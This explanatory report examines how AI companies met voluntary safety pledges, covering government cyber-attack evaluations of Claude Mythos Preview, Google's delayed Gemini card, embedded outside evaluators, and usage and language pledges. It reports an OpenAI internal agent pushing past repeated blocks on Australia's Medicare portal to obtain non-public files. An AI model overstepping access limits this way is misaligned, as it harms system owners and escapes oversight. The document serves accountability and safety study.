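### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The evaluation covers only cyberattacks.

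The institute used two kinds of test. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These range from tasks for non-specialists to tasks for experts. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack requires many steps across several computers, so the institute also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to finish the whole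 attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. The institute warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the machinery.

#### The second round

A month later, the institute reported on a newer version of the same model in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The table shows how many times each model completed the whole attack in ten attempts.

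| Simulated network | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two Mythos versions' nine successes on The Last Ones had been split at random among their 20 attempts, the versions would still have differed by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower results are better evidence of improvement, because no model had previously completed that range.

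Test results for one version of a model may not apply to another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, explains that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, but that participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, received a much stronger version from April. People arguing about whether the model was overhyped were partly discussing different versions. The institute's first report probably also described a weaker model than the one those participants received. A company that promises testing before release should say which version outsiders tested and how it differs from the one on sale.

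#### What the results can establish

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. It said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the test ranges had no human defenders, lacked many ordinary security tools, and gave the model no penalty for setting off alarms.

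The tests could also have underestimated the model. The institute limited each attempt on a range to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the model was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could run it longer.

A model's failure on a test is even harder to interpret than a success. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at an attack. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten in a row in about one of every 20 such tests. To rule out a success rate of 1% with the same confidence, a tester would need 299 failures in a row. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take nearly 30 billion tokens for a single task. Even then, the result would apply only to the tools and instructions the tester used.

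The institute's shorter tests are now too easy for the best models. The institute measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than the eight months it had estimated in November. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can show that the model is very capable but cannot measure how capable. The institute is now building ranges with active defences.

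These reports are useful to outsiders because the institute, rather than Anthropic, wrote them and published its successes, failures and doubts together. Defenders also got a concrete warning to install updates and control access to their systems. But an institute can produce such a report only if the company shares the model.

### What a system card should contain

Most readers learn about outside tests through the developer's own system card. The Seoul text doesn't mention system cards by name. It asks companies to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations, on which uses are appropriate, and on how they have carried out their commitments. A system card that did all this for one model would include:

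- what the model can and cannot do well, and what people should not use it for;
- how the company tested for each severe risk in its framework, with results that readers can compare with the thresholds;
- which safeguards the released model has and how well they worked in tests;
- which outsiders tested the model or its safeguards, what access they had and what they found;
- what kinds of information the company left out, and whether it has shared them privately with a government.

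A company could put some of this in other documents. The Seoul text sets no length or deadline for a card, and a company could comply with most of its wording by publishing long after a release. But a card is most useful at release, when customers are deciding whether to rely on the model and outsiders can still object to the company's reasoning.

Publishing reasons also lets outsiders find mistakes in them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noted that its own earlier research had found that people often answer this kind of question inaccurately. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance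 that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. The review shows that a confident conclusion in a company report can rest on weak evidence, though it doesn't prove that the risk was high. Readers would have found that weakness hard to see from a summary alone.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, though it called the model its most capable yet. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break two promises. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, and it had made the transparency commitments in Seoul.

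Google published a short model card later in April. On 28 April, more than a month after the launch, it added a 17-page document with details of specific tests. According to TIME, Google described "significant" improvements in areas including hacking in the document but did not consider them dangerous yet. Google also wrote that it had used "third-party external testers", without naming them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The activist group PauseAI organised the letter, and its members emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The signatories warned that releasing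 a model without details of its safety tests "sets a dangerous precedent". They also complained that Google had not disclosed whether the UK AI Security Institute was among the testers.

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the institute and with a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, and the security company Dreadnode. This reply came four months after the full report. It answered the complaint about who had tested the model but did not explain why the report was late. Critics also said that Google had given the institute no access before the release.

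Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. The Seoul promise to report a model's capabilities has no deadline, and a company need only consider outside tests before release "as appropriate", so Google could probably defend its conduct on both points. Its conduct is harder to defend under the White House promise to publish a report for each major release, since people would ordinarily expect the report to come with the release. Google also had little excuse for leaving the testers' names out of the report, because it later gave several of the names to a journalist, and the Seoul text asks companies to explain what part outsiders play.

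This delay probably did little harm, if Google was right that the model was not dangerous. But nobody outside Google could check that for the first month, while the public was using the model. Google also gained little from the delay, since a model card describes tests that the company should already have finished. If it had not finished them, that would be more worrying than the late card.

Some people who work on AI safety thought the letter was wrong to focus on public release. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before then, because a company's own staff use them first and thieves may steal them. A report published on launch day comes too late to address those dangers. This is a good argument for reporting earlier, and the events of 2026 made it look much stronger.

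### An unreported breach of a government website

In June 2026 an OpenAI research team asked an AI agent to look into public spending on medicines. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Although the site repeatedly blocked it, the agent got in and obtained public and non-public files.

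OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian government said the information on the portal was not sensitive. The slow reporting caused much of the anger. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails, and from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

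| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 85 |
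| 15 September | The agency reports the breach to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 89 |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for reporting such incidents, with six reports that do not include this one | 90 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | More than 95 |

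OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 55 days, which reflects poor monitoring. It found the incident only because the break-in at Hugging Face had led it to search its records. It then chose to wait another 29 days to report it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

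The government was slow as well. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for security tips, which attracted hoaxes. Staff checked it once a day, and nearly 36 hours passed before anyone began to deal with the message. The Australian officials most concerned with AI didn't hear about it for another week. A company that has broken into a government system should not rely on an inbox to report it, but governments should also provide a better way to send warnings if they want to receive them early.

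OpenAI's reporting framework puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", where the company aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying a public notice can be sensible, because an announcement could lead attackers to a weakness before anyone has fixed it. This is not a reason to delay a private warning. The owner of a vulnerable website needs to know quickly, because attackers may find the weakness on their own while it remains unfixed.

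The Seoul commitments contain no promise to tell the victims of such an incident that a model has found flaws in their systems. The related promise is to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws in AI models. So it would be hard to say that OpenAI broke the commitments, although it clearly fell short of what most people would expect of a careful company.

OpenAI apologised to the inquiry on 6 October. Kwon promised immediate notification in future, more monitoring during training and a review of agent activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the review was costing it more than $500,000 a day as it searched about 50 petabytes of data, using AI models for much of the reading. It also said it would welcome a legal duty to report AI security incidents.

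Kwon accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. That makes the case hard to judge as a test of voluntary reporting. OpenAI reported something embarrassing that it could probably have kept secret, and the press criticized it for reporting late. But a less honest company would have said nothing, and outsiders could not have told it apart from a company with no incidents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but Australians had no independent way to check this.

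### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing before a model's release cannot show what a company's agents did months earlier, or whether its staff noticed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and another researcher work at its offices, at first for two days and eventually for six. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and one of the three wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

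In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could watch a model during training, read internal documents and ask staff about their concerns, but the pledges left most of the terms open.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The choice drew an objection because the two companies had run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate an AI company while doing other significant business with it. An evaluator might soften its findings to protect a valuable contract, even if nobody told it to.

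METR's arrangement is more convincing. By 15 October, six of its employees had Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge without revealing the redacted material.

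Those terms required some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The worry is legitimate, but the details of how a company trained a model may be both the company's most valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves.

Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR has the highest level, which adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chemical and biological chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.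 How much weight the word "independent" deserves therefore depends on the evaluator's level.

METR published reviews of two other parts of the August report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without such access, so the reviews alone don't show how much the new arrangement helps. But Anthropic evidently did not prevent METR from publishing an uncomfortable finding. The November review, which found that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's model development, alarmed some people in the field and led to calls for regulation.

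#### OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month the company set out four areas for outsiders to test and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these principles was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is ordinary practice in computer security, but it can also let a company announce a problem and its solution at the same time.

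On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and press reports and the organisations' own announcements describe the limits.

| Evaluator | Task | Known limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
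| Goodfire | Examine models during training to find the causes of unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models |

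The evaluators' terms differ a lot from an employee's working conditions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This could discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

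Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company under investigation should not have the final say over so much of the investigation. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes are mostly public. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose four good organisations, but he says the programme clearly doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House rather than to Altman's pledge, which may mean that the company is lowering its target.

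Transluce has been unusually open about the conditions of its work with OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. It controls its own report, apart from redactions that OpenAI may request. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. They plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

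The agreement still prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will have access to at least one of them. OpenAI can reasonably want to keep unreleased products secret, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also an internal model. Under these terms, Transluce could report its findings about such a model to the board but not to the public.

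## Carrying out the pledges on adoption and wider access

The evaluators now working inside AI companies look mainly for rare and severe dangers. In New Delhi, companies also promised to find out more ordinary things, such as what people use AI for and how well it works in languages other than English. Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi commitments on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy, names eleven of them:

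- seven companies that had also signed in Seoul (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI);
- four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket).

None of the eleven is Chinese, although China endorsed the governments' declaration.

### What the companies promised

The Indian press published much of the wording. The table draws on The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) and Business Standard's *Global, Indian firms to work on adoption of AI, says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

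| | Usage data | Languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Publish statistics based on "anonymised, aggregated, and taxonomised usage data" | Test AI systems in some languages and cultural settings, and work with local groups on tests for under-represented ones |
| Deadline | The next summit | None reported |
| What the company may choose | Whether to publish its own figures or contribute to an international effort | The tools, the benchmarks and the systems it tests first |

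Like the Seoul promise to publish a framework, the usage pledge is fairly easy to check. But the companies tied its deadline to an event that didn't yet have a date. The date later chosen for that event, in Geneva, gives them 16 months.

The usage pledge concerns the adoption of AI "for economic purposes". A company could therefore keep it by publishing detailed figures on how accountants and programmers use its model, without saying how often people tried to use the model for a cyberattack. Figures on attempted cyberattacks would help outsiders judge the risks of a release, but nobody promised to provide them.

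The language pledge leaves companies even more freedom. They promised to test "a subset" of languages, so a company could presumably start with widely spoken ones that already have tests. The press accounts mention no promise to publish the results.

### How a company reports on usage

Microsoft was publishing usage figures before it signed. Two days before the signing, Microsoft executives Smith and Crampton (2026), in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, cited the company's latest AI Diffusion Report, which found that AI use in the Global North was roughly twice that in the Global South (broadly, the world's poorer countries). They also said the divide was still widening.

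A company producing such a figure first decides whose activity to count. Microsoft also contributes data to an AI adoption index that the World Bank is preparing. The data come from public code on GitHub, its site for programmers, and from combined usage figures for Azure Foundry, its cloud service for building AI applications. These sources are good for tracking software developers, but they wouldn't cover a nurse who asks another company's chatbot about a dose.

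Usage figures also depend on whether they count conversations or users. Suppose a service has 1,000 users. Ten are programmers who hold 100 conversations each, and the other 990 hold one each. A random sample of conversations would show that about half of use is programming, although only 1% of users are programmers. Both figures are correct, but a government planning its training budget needs to know which one it has.

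The company must then remove personal details. Deleting names is not enough, because a table of jobs by country might show that three judges in a small country used the model for a certain task, and their colleagues could guess who they were. The company can leave out any group below a minimum size, but it must also make sure that nobody can work out the missing number by subtracting the published groups from a published total. This protects privacy, but it is most likely to leave out the smallest countries and languages, which the commitments were partly meant to make visible.

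"Taxonomised" means that the company sorts usage into categories, such as tasks or occupations. No one can read millions of conversations, so an AI model would probably do most of the sorting. Even a small error rate can distort a rare category. If 2% of conversations are about medicine, and the model correctly labels 90% of those but wrongly labels 3% of the others as medical, the company will report 4.7%, more than double the true share. The company can correct for this by having people check a sample, and readers can judge the correction if the company publishes the error rates.

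Totals can also show the divide either widening or narrowing, depending on the measure. Suppose AI use rises from 20% to 24% of people in richer countries and from 10% to 13% in poorer ones. The gap grows from 10 to 11 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates falls from 2 to about 1.85. A regional average may also hide a country where hardly anyone uses AI.

The biggest limitation is that usage data doesn't show how AI affects jobs, which the Indian government gave as a main reason for the pledge. A company can see that people are asking its model to draft contracts, but not whether a law firm then hires fewer junior lawyers. To find that out, a government would have to combine the companies' figures with its own employment statistics. It would need several companies to use the same categories, and the published wording doesn't require them to.

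### Why a safety test in English may not carry over

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests partly from examples. If most of the examples are in English, the model may not recognise the same request in Tamil. A filter that the company built with English text may miss it too. Testers who rely on machine translation can make the problem harder to see. Smith and Crampton say that translated tests fail in predictable ways when local expressions change the meaning.

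A translated test also reflects the concerns of the people who wrote the original. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in parts of the West. A health test translated from English into Hindi might not cover it, so a model could pass without anyone knowing whether its advice on tuberculosis is sound.

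A company can build a better test by working with local people. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, worked with Indian community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha. According to Bhatia and colleagues, the workers told them which terms people use and how long they like an answer to be. This takes more time than translating a list of questions, and the company has to repeat much of the work for each region.

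Few languages have good tests. A Microsoft Research survey cited by Bhatia and colleagues found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Microsoft is helping to extend AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, with a pilot set of 7,000 prompts that combine text and images in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean.

Microsoft's announcement of the pilot contains no scores, but the number of prompts gives an idea of what a test using them could show. If the prompts were divided equally, each language would have 1,400. If a model gave unsafe answers to 5% of those, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, which is good enough for comparing languages. But if the 1,400 prompts were divided equally among ten kinds of danger, the margin for each kind would be nearly four points, and testers couldn't reliably distinguish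 a failure rate of 5% from one of 8%.

How a company should combine results from different languages depends on the harm it is worried about. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in four languages and 90% in a fifth, for an average of 96.4%. An attacker can choose the language or use a translation program, so for deliberate misuse the 90% matters most, even if few people speak that language. For bad medical advice, it makes more sense to weight each language by the number of people who will use it. If companies include dangerous requests in their tests, the language pledge could improve protection against severe misuse as well as everyday service.

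### What companies have delivered, and where they report it

A company that had published no usage findings by the end of 2026 would not yet have broken its promise. The language pledge is harder to track because much related work was already under way. According to The Asia Group, Anthropic announced locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations at the summit, and Cohere's research arm released models that work in more than 70 languages. Releasing a multilingual model doesn't show that anyone has tested how safely it behaves in each language. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions contributions to MLCommons benchmarks, which fit the pledge but may have happened without it.

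The Asia Group expected signatories to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs this framework to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The G7 countries drew up the code in 2023 under Japan's presidency.

The OECD launched the framework in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists the 13 companies that first agreed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include Meta, Cohere or any of the four Indian developers, so about half of the known New Delhi signatories were not among the first supporters. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting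 Framework*.

On 28 May 2026, after the New Delhi summit, the OECD launched a simpler version 2.0 of the framework to attract a wider range of organisations, especially small and medium-sized firms. Companies can report at any time, but the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires them to report at least once a year and to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

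This channel is convenient but provides only a weak check on companies. The new questionnaire relies heavily on multiple-choice answers, which make it quicker to complete and easier to compare across companies. But a ticked box shows only that a company claims to test in several languages. To judge the quality of that testing, a reader would need the list of languages, the number of prompts and the failure rates. The OECD also designed the framework to monitor the Hiroshima code, so a company could complete its annual report without accounting separately for what it signed in New Delhi.

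In *Building Momentum*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promised to track what companies and governments had agreed at each summit and how far they had carried it out. Bhatia and colleagues call for tests by people independent of the companies and regular publication of detailed results. Without these, they warn, the language pledge could become a "mere box-checking exercise".

### Which investments were new

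The summits in Paris and New Delhi also led to promises of money, which drew far more attention than the usage data. The Asia Group reports that Indian officials confirmed commitments of more than $250 billion. Its list of the main deals separates some of the new plans from old ones.

| Investor | Amount | What it pays for | Was it new? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion over seven years | Data centres, renewable power and AI services in India | No earlier plan mentioned |
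| Adani Group | $100 billion | Data centres with renewable power in India | No earlier plan mentioned, but it builds on partnerships with Google and Microsoft |
| Microsoft | $50 billion by 2030 | AI infrastructure and related work across the Global South | Already planned |
| Google | $15 billion | An AI hub in Visakhapatnam | Already planned |
| Google | $30 million | A programme for AI in government | Listed among its summit announcements |
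| Yotta Data Services | $2–3 billion | Computing capacity with Nvidia chips | No earlier plan mentioned |
| Group led by Blackstone | $600 million | A controlling stake in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud company | No earlier plan mentioned |

The two largest sums, $210 billion together, came from Indian conglomerates that are not among the known signatories of the New Delhi commitments. The largest figures from signatories were mostly restatements of existing plans.

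Microsoft said only that it was "on pace" to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade. In its previous financial year it had spent more than $8 billion on data centres serving the Global South and more than $2 billion on technology and training programmes there. At that rate, it would reach $50 billion in five years. The money may still do a lot of good, but the announcement doesn't show that the summit led Microsoft to spend more.

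The same caution applies to the investment total of more than €109 billion that President Macron announced in Paris, because investors can spread a commitment over many years, reduce it later, or include projects they had already approved. Such totals would be more useful to readers if governments stated how much of the money investors had first announced elsewhere.

These deals also affect bargaining between governments and companies. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) observes that a forum on safety had become a place for governments to make deals with large AI companies. A government that hopes to attract a data centre may be reluctant to press a potential investor on its safety framework.

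### Whether the wider agenda came at the expense of safety

The New Delhi summit drew 300,000 people according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, and more than 500,000 according to The Asia Group. About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit. Brookings argues that the agenda moved towards adoption because much of the world wants to benefit from AI and fears being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that don't suit local needs.

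This is a strong argument for the change. A chatbot that gives medical information in a poorly supported language poses a more immediate risk to its users than a novel biological weapon does, and the first summits offered those users little. Casovan writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that languages came up in almost every session she attended, and that AI governance still relies largely on Western experience. Bhatia and colleagues credit the language pledge to years of work by researchers and civil society groups, so it would be unfair to say the companies invented it to look good.

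The wider agenda also got the United States to sign, which it had refused to do in Paris. Its delegate in New Delhi still said his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI, but Brookings thinks the signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation.

The opposing view is that companies exchanged demanding promises for easy ones. The New Delhi pledges require staff time and some research money. They can also help a company commercially, since it learns where its product is popular and how to sell it in more languages. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they would never require a company to withhold a model, even if a test in Hindi showed that the model helped attackers.

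The seven companies that signed both texts are still Seoul signatories and have all published safety frameworks, so they did not literally exchange one set of promises for the other. But they could be praised for new promises without accounting for the old ones. Anthropic signed in New Delhi in the same month that it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. One reason it gave for dropping the promise was the political turn towards growth, of which the summit's agenda was an example.

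The meeting also covered safety. Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, and 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere started a network for AI safety research suited to developing countries. Safety and wider access overlap in language testing. If a company published how often its model refuses dangerous requests in each language it supports, Indian users would learn whether its safeguards work in their languages, and others would learn in which languages attackers are most likely to get past them.

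## How much of the change the summits caused

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have written safety frameworks, set thresholds, let government institutes test their models and sometimes paused their own work. The summits asked for all of this. But over the same years the companies made promises to the White House, faced new laws and had accidents with their own models. Any of these might have led them to do the same things.

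Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the summits, but four tests help to narrow it down:

- Timing: whether the practice began after the summit. A summit can't have started something that already existed, although it may have spread it.
- Deadlines: whether companies acted close to a date that a summit had set. General pressures such as public concern build up gradually, so they are a poor explanation for a sudden cluster.
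- Citation: whether a company names the summit as its reason. This is the weakest evidence, because giving credit costs nothing.
- Comparison: whether companies that signed behaved differently from similar ones that did not. The difference may exaggerate a summit's influence, since a company is more willing to promise what it already plans to do.

### The order of events

Most of the dates below come from Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's index of company policies, *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Anthropic gives the exact date of its first policy in the changelog of a later version.

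| Date | What appeared | Nearest summit | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments by seven companies to the White House | Over three months before Bletchley | The US government |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy | Six weeks before Bletchley | An idea from ARC Evals, now METR |
| 27 October 2023 | Safety policies from the same seven companies | Five days before Bletchley | A request from the British technology secretary |
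| December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | A month after Bletchley | Work under way by October |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework | Days before Seoul | Work under way by October 2023 |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta's framework | One week before Paris | The promise made in Seoul |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft's framework | Two days before Paris | The promise made in Seoul |
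| March 2026 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | A month after New Delhi | New legal duties |

Anthropic's first policy fails the timing test. In its announcement, Anthropic said that ARC Evals had originated the idea and "inspired our approach". The policy itself also refers to emerging government policy, so the prospect of regulation may have had some influence. At Bletchley, Amodei explained the policy to the assembled governments, so in this case a company brought the idea to the summit. He said, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, that Anthropic had written the policy because the risks of such a fast-moving technology were hard to measure.

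The British government has a better claim to credit for the safety policies that companies published on 27 October. They appeared before the summit, but the technology secretary had asked for them in September, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. It is much less clear how much the request changed what the companies did. The government said in a guide issued the same day, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, that it had collected practices some companies were already using and others that academics and civil society groups were considering. It left the companies to decide which ones applied to them.

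#### The Cambridge review

Before the summit began, 15 researchers led from Cambridge, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared the policies of six companies with the British guide. They gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it possibly met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84 points across 42 practices. At least two people checked every score.

The guide also asked each company for a policy on "responsible capability scaling", specifying in advance what level of danger would make the company slow down or pause. This was an early description of a safety framework.

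| Company | Score | Policy on capability scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 82% | Already published |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | In preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | Not published |
| Meta | 48% | Not published |

The request led companies to describe their existing practices, but a month was too short for most of them to produce the document the government wanted most. Only Anthropic had a finished one, although the government said in its press release that several companies were already putting the idea into action.

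Some differences in score reflect how carefully the companies answered. Anthropic lost most of its points on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users. All six companies met the request to do research on AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the request might be too vague. None of the companies invited outsiders to assess its training data. None was ready for the worst cases of misuse either, for instance with a plan to withdraw a model quickly.

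The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* in 2023. The review judged that none of the companies' policies was close to adequate, though some were much better than others. It considered most of the UK government's requests reasonable but noted that the government had not asked for independent risk assessments.

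OpenAI's December 2023 framework appears to be a renamed version of the policy it had been preparing in October. Google DeepMind was also preparing a policy by then, and published it the same month as the Seoul summit. The summit probably influenced when Google DeepMind published more than whether it did. Nobody had set the summit as a deadline, but a company about to promise a framework in public looks better if it already has one.

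#### The Paris deadline

The deadline test gives its strongest result for Paris. In August 2024, three months after Seoul, METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 its comparison covered twelve companies. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted the same twelve and said that over half of the frameworks had appeared that year. Since METR had listed all twelve by March, at least seven companies must have published, or in xAI's case drafted, a framework in the first three months of 2025. METR added no new companies in December.

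A summit deadline explains this pattern better than growing public concern, because concern did not stop growing in March. The pattern also means the summits had little further effect on companies that missed the deadline. Stelling and colleagues write that twelve companies published frameworks following the Seoul summit, which is a slight overstatement because three of those companies already had one.

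#### What companies say about their reasons

The industry gives the Seoul summit some credit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, advises its members on how to apply safety frameworks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the forum acknowledges such frameworks as the core of the Seoul commitments.

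Matching a company's action to a summit commitment is weak evidence that the commitment caused it. Anthropic, for example, keeps a web page that matches each of its public promises with what it has done. A single risk assessment can count towards the White House commitments, the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments at once. A reader can learn from the page that Anthropic did the assessment, but not which promise led to it or whether the company would have done it anyway.

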